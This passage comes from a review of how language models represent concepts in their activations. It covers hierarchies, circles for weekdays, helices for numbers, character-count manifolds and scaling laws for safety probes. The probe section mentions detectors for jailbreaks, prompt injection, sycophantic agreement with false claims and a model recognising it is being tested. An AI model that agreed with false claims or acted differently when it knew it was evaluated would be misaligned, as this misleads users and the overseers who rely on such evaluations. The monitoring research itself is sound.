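In 2025, Park and colleagues extended their theory of the final layer from pairs such as male/female to whole categories. In this theory, alternatives within a category form the corners of a shape, such as a triangle for mammal, bird and fish. The theory also holds that the step from a category to a subcategory is perpendicular to the category's vector, because making an animal more specifically a mammal should not change how strongly it counts as an animal. For example, using invented numbers, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "bird" is (2, 0, 1), then the steps from animal to mammal and from animal to bird are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), both perpendicular to (2, 0, 0).

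Park and colleagues found these right angles in real models, and the angles disappeared when they replaced the parent category's vector with a random one. Lee and colleagues point out that this replacement must remove the right angles. A random vector r is nearly perpendicular to the mammal vector m, so the dot product of m − r with r is about −‖r‖², which cannot be zero. If both vectors have length one, the cosine similarity is about −0.71, whatever m represents.

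Park and colleagues' inner product depends on whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Golechha and colleagues (2024) raised the broader objection that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular, so they pass the test without representing any hierarchy. The shapes are weak evidence too, because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle.

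These objections concern the evidence from angles and do not affect Sakata and colleagues' results on new branches. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also found a hierarchy without relying on exact right angles. In both static word embeddings and language models, the main directions of variation separate the broadest categories first and finer ones later.

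### Parts and wholes

Park and colleagues' original study of Llama 2 7B found directions for gender, translation, word forms and country–capital pairs, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. Static embeddings had also done badly on part–whole pairs in the BATS test.

One likely reason is that a country has one capital but a car has an engine, doors and wheels, so no single step can lead from "car" to all of them. Sakata and colleagues' success with "part of" for locations is consistent with this, because they mapped each part to its whole, and each place had only one answer. They also used affine maps in intermediate layers, while Park and colleagues looked for one shared step in the final layer, so an affine map might still work for ordinary parts and wholes.

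### How well each concept has replicated

The table is ordered roughly from the strongest replication to the weakest, based on the number of model families and whether interventions changed the output. "Linear" means only that researchers could fit a direction or map in each model.

| Concept | Models tested | Linear? | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen3.5 | Yes, and interventions work | Tone and audience alter how sentiment is represented |
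| Truth of simple statements | Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen3.5 | Yes, from the middle layers, and interventions work | Counting, sycophantic lies, many answers the model writes itself |
| Places and dates | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and others | Yes, with good evidence of use only for dates | Weak ordering within countries, failure on continents left out of the fitting |
| Order of facts in a prompt | Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 | Yes, and interventions work | Much weaker steering in Llama |
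| Pleasant or unpleasant emotion | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 2 and 4, Apertus | Yes, with steering tested only in Claude | Clearest at different depths in different models |
| Grammaticality | GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo, Llama 3, Qwen3 | Yes, with modest accuracy and no test of use | Some constructions, the smallest Pythia, transfer between languages |
| Membership of a category | Llama 3, Qwen3 | Yes, within one domain | Edits to research topics, edits across domains, most edits in Qwen3 14B |
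| Factual relations | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 13B, OLMo | For about half of the relations tested | Company and chief executive, star and constellation |
| A thing and its parts | Static embeddings, Llama 2 7B | No single direction found | Untested with affine maps |

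## Circles, helices and other structure that one direction cannot hold

The days of the week form a cycle, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Representing this cycle as a circle takes two dimensions, because placing the days in order along a line would put two neighboring days at opposite ends.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place day d at an angle of d × 360°/7, which is about 51.4° per day. The coordinates of each day are the cosine and sine of its angle:

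| Day | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neighbouring days on the circle are 0.87 apart, including Sunday and Monday. But Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate. Tilting the axis by 10° gives every day a different value, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every other axis also puts the days out of order, because a point moving around the circle goes up the axis for half the circle and back down for the other half.

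Moving forward by some number of days is a rotation. A rotation by θ takes (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). Three days is about 154°, which takes Saturday to (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. Adding a fixed vector would not work, because the steps between days differ: Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). A rotation is multiplication by a matrix, so "three days after" is still an affine map, like those that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to factual relations.

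### When two dimensions form one feature

Any two unrelated features span a plane, so a plane alone is not evidence of a multidimensional feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). They suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
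- Mixture: the activations fall into groups that never overlap, and one group varies along fewer dimensions than the whole. The example here is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

Real activations rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close the activations come. Their separability index is the least information one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. Our ideal week is hard to split by either measure, because a cosine of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the sine, and a narrow band can hold at most two of the seven days.

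To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 on the two indices combined. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. The activations rebuilt from these groups usually varied most along a direction that reflected how strongly the feature was present. This strength changes the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

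### Do the models use the circles?

Engels and colleagues gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B, which also had both circles, correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would have by guessing. A model can therefore have a circle without being able to calculate with it, perhaps because the circle comes from symmetrical patterns in how people write about dates.

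For the two larger models, the researchers fitted linear probes to activations at the name of the day or month, to predict the cosine and sine of its angle on the circle. They then replaced both values with those for another day or month and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mostly on the angle.

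These interventions show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they rotate it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues swapped part of the activation between questions. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of a month question into an addition problem, the model gave the ordinary sum (or the sum plus 100) more than 60% of the time, and never a month. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 did the addition for months, days, hours and plain numbers. At the end of the prompt, a circle for the answer became reliably detectable only at layers 22–25.

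This also helps explain why most of the model's mistakes occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". A rotation would need no extra step there, but a model that adds 2 to 12 has to convert 14 into 2.

### Numbers on a helix

The addition itself seems to use circles, but with periods other than seven days or twelve months. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for a number *a* as a matrix multiplied by nine values: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first value gives a line and each cosine and sine pair gives a circle. Together they form a generalised helix.

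On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7 and 17 share a position because they have the same last digit. They have different positions on the line and on the circle with period 100. To add 7 and 8, a model could add their angles. On the period-10 circle, these are 252° and 288°, which add up to 540°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 180°, the position of 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 25.2° and 28.8°, which add up to 54°, the position of 15.

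To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem with a different first number, then inserted the fitted helix for the original number. They measured how far this raised the score of the original answer:

| What they inserted | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| The original activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
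| Polynomial curve | 3.09 |

The circles alone did nearly as well as the helix, so most of the information that matters for addition is periodic. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in random order, had no such effect. For multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the main directions of variation, so the representation of numbers probably includes more than a helix.

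The researchers call the proposed method of adding angles the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the end of the prompt, MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. Feucht and colleagues later changed Llama's answers about months and days using probes for these number circles that were fitted only to plain addition, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. The features affect Llama's answers but may not determine them alone.

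The same periods appear in many models. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the vectors for number tokens in GPT-2, Llama 3 and 4, DeepSeek-V3, Mamba and even GloVe. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the similarities between number vectors match across families, although the Phi models fit less well. Both results concern vectors at the model's input, so they do not show that all these models add in the same way.

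### Counting the characters in a line

Text often has a fixed line width, as in old emails and source code. To predict where a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variation. Yet a linear probe predicted the count after layer 1 with an R-squared of 0.985, which would be excellent evidence for a direction by the standards of the studies of latitude and dates. A linear probe can have a very high R-squared on such a curve because it only needs one direction along which the count rises steadily, however the curve bends in other directions.

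The model uses the curve to predict line breaks. Removing the six dimensions that contain the curve seriously worsened only those predictions. Within those dimensions, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The model also appears to compute by rotation here. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width, which produces a large dot product when the end of the line is near.

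T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) is a partial reproduction in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the best linear probe at any layer, the share of variation among the average activations in three dimensions, and how often the model predicted a line break where one was due:

| Model | R-squared | Variation in three dimensions | Line breaks predicted |
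|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12–20% across sizes |
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.791 | 97.1% | Not given |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.491 | 98.2% | 64–75% across sizes |

A smooth, ordered curve appeared in the models with high probe scores, but it was less clear in GPT-2, which is also bad at the task. Apart from GPT-2, the probe's score is a poor guide to performance. The count is slightly easier to read in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, yet the larger model predicts far more line breaks. Gemma 3 4B has a low R-squared, although its family does well at the task.

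In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the curve makes one full turn about every 155 characters. That may reflect the test's 150-character lines more than the models themselves, and testing other line widths would settle the question. T-Tech did not intervene on the curve, so the reproduction tests the curve's shape but not whether the models use it.

### Why a curve might be better than a line

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that curves are a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, while a single line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

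Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, add that later layers can compute more with linear operations when values lie on a curve. If the values of a count z lie on a straight line, a weighted sum of the coordinates can only rise or fall as z grows, so it can't pick out counts near 40. On a curve with coordinates z and z², the weighted sum 80z − z² is 1,600 at a count of 40 but 1,500 at 30 and 50. Claude has features that pick out a range of counts in this way, including one that responds to counts between about 35 and 55.

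Modell and colleagues describe a feature as a set of values with distances between them. For example, years form an interval, and dates in the calendar year form a loop. A representation manifold is the shape these values trace out in activation space. If nearby values have nearby directions and each value has its own direction, an interval becomes a curve and a loop remains a loop, though it may bend. They also proved that if cosine similarity falls with the distance between nearby values in the same way everywhere, distance along the manifold is proportional to distance between the values.

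In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but the more recent ones are further apart. The spacing fits the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On that scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910.

### A ring or seven spokes

A curve through the years has a point for every year, but the circle for the week has only seven days, and it is less clear whether the arcs between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues thought they might. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

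In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for the seven possible answers to questions about days of the week. When they moved the activation along this curve at layer 28 of 32, the model's probabilities shifted gradually from each day to the next. Moving it in a straight line instead made the probabilities jump between non-adjacent days. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along a matching curve through the model's output probabilities, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances.

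In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out that a curve fitted through seven points has arcs between them whether or not the model uses those arcs. They fitted the same kind of curve to activations at the day's name in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", but moved the activation along it at layer 2. The output now changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing quickly between days.

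They then measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at the end of the sentence, seven-eighths of the way through the model. Earlier work had found that activations from real text tend to lie where small changes have little effect. The table shows how many times larger the effect was between days than at the days themselves:

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
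|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the plotted shape | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, each day has a stable region that extends inwards and outwards from the circle like a spoke. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern is weak and appears only along the circle. Llama has a separate token for each weekday, which explains some of the effect, but the seven regions remained when the researchers excluded those tokens from the output.

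If the arcs did represent something, some text should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues looked for it in Llama in three ways.

They started with clock time, using sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday". About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. The time shifted the day's position on the circle, as Engels and colleagues had seen, but by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.

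Uncertainty between two days did not produce activations in the arcs between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", more balanced wording moved the activation towards the centre along one day's spoke, not round the circle towards the other day. Five other wordings of the uncertainty gave the same result, although the spokes of adjacent days were too close together to separate cleanly.

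In natural text, the preceding words mostly moved the whole circle of days without moving days around it, which at first hid the gaps between days. Across 32,799 web excerpts ending in the name of a day, activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven separate clusters appeared.

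The smooth steering result still stands, but it has a different explanation. At layer 28, little computation remains before the output, so changing the activation gradually also changes the output gradually. When Gupta and colleagues used the same questions as Wurgaft and colleagues but steered the day's name at layer 2, the output changed in steps again.

The sensitivity test is less conclusive, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers don't yet know why these stable regions exist or whether they reliably mark natural activations. The three searches for intermediate text are more direct evidence, but they covered only one model. The week also has just seven discrete values, so the result may not hold for colours or years. In Claude, for instance, probes for character counts were typically off by about five characters, so neighbouring counts overlap, unlike Monday and Tuesday.

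### What a circle refutes

As with longitude, linear probes can read the cosine and sine of a day's angle, so the weekday circle is compatible with linear readout. It is a counterexample only to the narrower claim that each concept is represented by a single direction.

It also matters whether the concept we count is "Tuesday" or "day of the week". In the ideal week, the dot product with Tuesday's position is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the rest, so a probe with a cut-off of 0.8 would pick out only Tuesday. "Tuesday" therefore has a direction even though "day of the week" does not. If Gupta and colleagues are right, the seven separate directions better describe what the model represents, and the circle describes how similar those directions are.

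Linear readout also works for shapes with more dimensions. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich used three linear formulas to place 188 stars, constellations and other objects on a sphere. They tested seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2. In six of them, the best R-squared for objects left out of the fitting was 0.65–0.85, with typical errors of 12–21°. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, but it gave coordinates within 1° for over 70% of the objects when asked directly. The sphere was much weaker when the prompt did not ask what lies near an object. Nobody has yet shown what the models use the sphere for.

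A linear probe can fail even when number vectors have periodic structure. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same text and found a stronger period-10 pattern in an LSTM, an older recurrent design, than in a transformer. A linear probe could usually identify a number's last digit from the transformer's vectors, but did no better than chance on the LSTM's. The LSTM's average vectors for the ten digits differed, but numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the groups overlapped. Some small recurrent networks use magnitude-based codes, which challenge linear readout more directly than any circle does.

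## Model size, training stage and newer generations

Linear probes seem to work better in larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and dates were most accurate in the largest Llama 2, and model size was the best predictor of how many grammatical constructions Li and Kim's probes could detect. But neither study varied the number of labelled examples along with model size. A weak result in a small model could therefore mean either that the model represents the concept poorly or that the probe needed more data.

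In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) probed 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters: seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and 13 models from Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, OLMo 3 and Mistral AI's Ministral 3. For each model, they trained probes on between 32 and a million labels, then tested them on 36,000 other examples.

Their datasets cover six tasks and consist of minimal pairs, two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the topic. In the truth dataset, one pair contains "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps".

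The study used two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one token's activation at one layer, like most probes in earlier studies. The all-layer probe scores each token with a weighted sum of its activations from every layer, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest.

### Error falls steadily with size

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on truth fell from 0.18 in Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.056 in Qwen2.5 72B. The errors for the seven sizes roughly follow a power law:

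E(N) = A N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and E(N) is the floor, the error that the probe approaches as the number of labels grows. A is the predicted floor at one billion parameters, and α sets how steeply the floor falls as models grow. For truth in Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the model's size multiplies the floor by 2^(−0.216), or about 0.86. Qwen2.5 7B has 7.62 billion parameters, so its predicted floor is 0.147 × 7.62^(−0.216), or about 0.095.

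Every Qwen2.5 model was within 0.012 of this line, but error did not fall with every increase in size. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to two neighbouring sizes at a time, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. It became stable only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest. Finding no improvement between a 3B and a 7B model is therefore weak evidence against the trend.

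A stricter test is to predict the error of models left out of the fit. When fitted to only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, the law predicted the error of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 15 of 22 cases. Assuming that the larger models had the same error as the 3B model was that accurate in only 5 cases. Wu and Wei also tried formulas in which error levels off above zero in very large models, but found almost no sign of levelling off up to 72 billion parameters.

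Probes may do better on larger models partly because those models know more facts. The truth dataset includes obscure people and places, and a probe can't detect a false statement if the model never learned the fact. But error fell even faster on the sycophancy dataset, by about 25% per doubling of model size. In that dataset, an assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim, and Wu and Wei kept only facts that the post-trained Qwen2.5 0.5B had judged correctly. This suggests that known facts are also easier for probes to read in larger models, although the 0.5B model must have guessed some of its correct answers.

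### Larger models need fewer labels

With very few labels, a probe is close to guessing, which gives an error of 0.5. Wu and Wei describe the fall from there to the floor with a second law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels, and B is a constant fitted once for each family and task. The fraction B / (B + D√N) is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that the probe has not yet closed. It is 1 with no labels and one half when D equals B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get halfway.

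For Qwen2.5 on truth, B is 3,427. With 1,000 labels, D√N for the 7B model is 1,000 × 2.76 = 2,760, so the fraction B/(B + D√N) is 3,427/6,187, or about 0.55. The predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.55, or about 0.32. With about 1,240 labels, the probe's error should fall halfway from 0.5 to its floor of 0.095.

The 7B model did worse. When the law was fitted to that model alone, the halfway point was about 2,100 labels, and the error never fell to 0.10, even with a million labels. Across all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and number of labels, the law's predictions were typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115. The square root is also approximate. When Wu and Wei let the exponent on N vary, it ranged from 0.11 in Ministral 3 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5, compared with 0.5 for a square root.

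These are the constants for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5:

| Task | What the probe has to detect | A | α | Effect of doubling size on error | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | A harmful request | 0.054 | 0.412 | × 0.75 | 112 |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with a false claim | 0.115 | 0.411 | × 0.75 | 1,326 |
| Truth | A false statement | 0.147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | 3,427 |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside text that urges the model to comply | 0.172 | 0.207 | × 0.87 | 2,135 |
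| Prompt injection | A harmful request inside data such as an email or web page | 0.093 | 0.189 | × 0.88 | 111 |
| Policy violation | Content that breaks a given rule | 0.129 | 0.162 | × 0.89 | 2,388 |

The size law fits the policy violation task least well. The labels for this task come from a mixture of human votes, lists of categories and judgements by language models, so some are probably wrong. In Gemma 4, α for this task was only 0.04, so doubling the model's size lowered the error by about 3%.

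Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, similarly found that probes for detecting spam tended to need fewer spam examples on larger Qwen3 models, although the number did not fall with every increase in size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the probes on many ordinary emails and only a few spam ones. They used only emails that the model itself could classify, so the trend is probably not just due to larger models recognising more spam.

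### One layer is enough in large models

The all-layer probe can combine evidence from the whole network, so its success does not show that a single direction is enough. The last-token probe tests this more directly, and its error also fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family. On the truth task, every model was within 0.018 of its family's line. The last-token probe's error fell more gradually as labels were added, so Wu and Wei raised B and D√N in the second law to a power g, which was 0.61 for Qwen2.5.

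With few labels, the last-token probe did better than the all-layer probe, probably because it has far fewer weights to fit (3,584 versus 100,352 in Qwen2.5 7B). The all-layer probe overtook it at between 10,000 and 32,000 labels. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher in the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher in the 32B and 72B models. In the largest models, one direction at one layer and token therefore separates true from false almost as well as the all-layer probe.

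Making the probe nonlinear did not help. Wu and Wei replaced the weighted sum in the last-token probe with a small neural network of 16, 64 or 256 hidden units. Across 13 models from Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, this lowered the AUROC on truth by an average of 0.003, 0.004 and 0.001. The probes had a million labels, so a lack of training data probably doesn't explain the result. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports a similar finding for probes that estimate whether a model's claims are correct. More complex probes improved results on some weak inputs but did not consistently transfer better.

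### Families and generations

The size law held in every family, but with different constants. The last column in the table below compares the families at the same size, using each family's law.

| Family | Sizes tested | A | α | Effect of doubling size on error | B | Floor at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | 3,427 | 0.094 |
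| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.133 | 0.405 | × 0.76 | 404 | 0.057 |
| Gemma 4 | 4, from E2B to 31B | 0.145 | 0.335 | × 0.79 | 1,252 | 0.072 |
| Ministral 3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.107 | 0.104 | × 0.93 | 1,449 | 0.086 |
| OLMo 3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.152 | 0.174 | × 0.89 | 2,848 | 0.106 |

By this estimate, a Qwen3.5 model with 8 billion parameters is about as easy to read as Qwen2.5 72B, whose measured error was 0.056. The estimate is rough because one Qwen3.5 model's error was 0.018 from its family's line. The two generations are much closer at one billion parameters (0.133 and 0.147), so the newer generation's advantage grows with size.

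Qwen1.5, from early 2024, was harder to read than either. Wu and Wei tested only its 0.5B, 1.8B and 4B models, and its last-token probe errors of 0.14–0.29 were higher than those of any other family at similar sizes. Truth has therefore become easier to read with each Qwen generation tested. A newer model from a different family is not always easier to read, since OLMo 3 came out about a year after Qwen2.5 but has a higher error floor at 8 billion parameters.

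The slopes for Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 are uncertain because each family covers a narrow range of model sizes. Some groups of Qwen2.5 models covering a similar range gave equally shallow slopes. The slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are steeper than any from comparable groups of Qwen2.5 models, so they probably reflect real differences between the families. The cause can't be identified from this comparison, because a new generation usually changes both the training data and the architecture.

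### During pre-training

Saved copies of a single model from different points in its training, called checkpoints, remove most of these differences. Wu and Wei fitted last-token probes for truth to checkpoints of OLMo 3 from its pre-training, the stage in which it learned to predict text. These are the errors with a million labels:

| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 steps (7B) or 15,000 steps (32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
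| End of the first stage of pre-training | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Early in training, the 32B model was harder to read than the finished 7B model, despite having more than four times as many parameters. Later pre-training lowered the error by roughly another 30%. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how easy a model is to read when models differ greatly in their amount of training. A law that includes both size and length of training might explain some of the differences between families, but Wu and Wei did not fit one.

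Not every concept becomes steadily easier to decode as models grow. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models prompts that paired names with six tasks, added distracting text and then asked for one name's task. Guessing among the six tasks would be right 17% of the time. At the end of the models' training, probes at a middle layer were about that accurate for the 160M and 410M models. For the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, probe accuracy rose during training to 65–71%. This looks more like a threshold than a power law, although a different layer might have given different results.

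Ravulapalli and Chadha also steered the models on prompts they had answered incorrectly. At training step 8,000 of 143,000, steering Pythia-1.4B towards the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 mistakes, while steering it towards the probe's answer fixed only 56. At the end of training, the figures were 241 and 174 out of 271. The 1.4B model therefore already responded strongly to steering at step 8,000, when the probe was still a poor guide to the correct answer. In the 6.9B model, both kinds of steering became much more effective during training.

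### After post-training

Companies mostly deploy post-trained models, but Wu and Wei fitted their main laws to base models. They also ran the last-token probe on the post-trained versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, and its error on truth was lower at every size. With 100,000 labels, it was 0.60–0.87 times the error in the matching base model. The slope was similar (α was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the base models), so post-training lowered error overall more than it changed how error depends on size.

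In OLMo 3, post-training lowered the error with a million labels from 0.111 to 0.096 in the 7B model and from 0.072 to 0.062 in the 32B model. Almost all of this reduction occurred during supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers.

Some of the gain may come from the prompt format. The last-token probe reads the activation at the end of a chat template, just before the assistant would reply. Post-training extensively trains a model to prepare an answer at that point. Probing the same statements without the template would show how much of the gain remains.

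These directions seem to exist in some form before post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes that detect whether an OLMo model recognises that it is being tested. The directions in three successive post-trained versions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B, far above what unrelated directions would give.

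A direction found before fine-tuning can still affect a model's output afterwards, even if a newly fitted one would be more accurate. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) reports that adding a steering vector from a pre-training checkpoint to a fine-tuned OLMo-7B raised its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 47% to 67%. The share of informative answers fell only from 98% to 96%, so the model did not become more truthful simply by declining to answer.

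### Why earlier tests missed the trend

AUROC can't go above 1, so improvements look smaller as a probe gets closer to perfect. On general harm, the size law gives an AUROC of 0.987 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.991 for the 72B model. Both round to 0.99, but the error (1 − AUROC) falls by 28%, from 0.0128 to 0.0092.

On many public datasets, probes reach this ceiling with very few labels. Wu and Wei tested the all-layer probe in Qwen2.5 7B on 14 public safety datasets. With only 32 labels, its AUROC was 0.90 or higher on seven of them. None of the 14 had enough examples to train on more than about 32,000 labels, so researchers could not measure performance on the harder ones beyond that point.

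These datasets are easy partly because the words alone can predict the label. A classifier that used only the words in each example, with no language model, reached an AUROC of 0.70–1.00 on all 14. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found the same weakness in four of seven public benchmarks for detecting broken rules. If a label depends on vocabulary, a small model that represents individual words well can match a large one.

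Early saturation of probing accuracy also hides changes during training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed OLMo 2 1B for moral content using sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed flat until step 36,000, the last checkpoint tested. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* similarly found that OLMo-7B's middle layers could separate several safety-related categories soon after early pre-training.

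With pairs like betrayed/greeted, Reblitz-Richardson's probes became reliably better than chance at training step 1,000. When the moral difference depended on context, as in giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, they reached that point at about step 5,000. The easier pairs showed when the model could distinguish moral words from neutral ones, which it could do well before it could combine words into a moral judgement.

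Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise the activations could tolerate before a probe failed. This tolerance continued to change after accuracy levelled off, but most of the change disappeared after a correction for the larger activations in later layers. This difference in size between layers does not affect comparisons at the same layer. Probes had almost equal accuracy (74–75%) on models further trained on three kinds of text, but activations from the model trained on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong" tolerated less noise than those from the models trained on ordinary prose.

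### Better readout, but not better transfer

The scaling laws describe probes tested on text similar to their training text. The truth dataset is a partial exception, because Wu and Wei tested the probes on types of fact left out of training, such as who is married to whom. But those facts came from the same database and were stated in similarly short sentences. Wu and Wei also fitted a new probe to each model and did not compare directions between models, so lower error in larger models is not evidence that their directions are becoming more alike.

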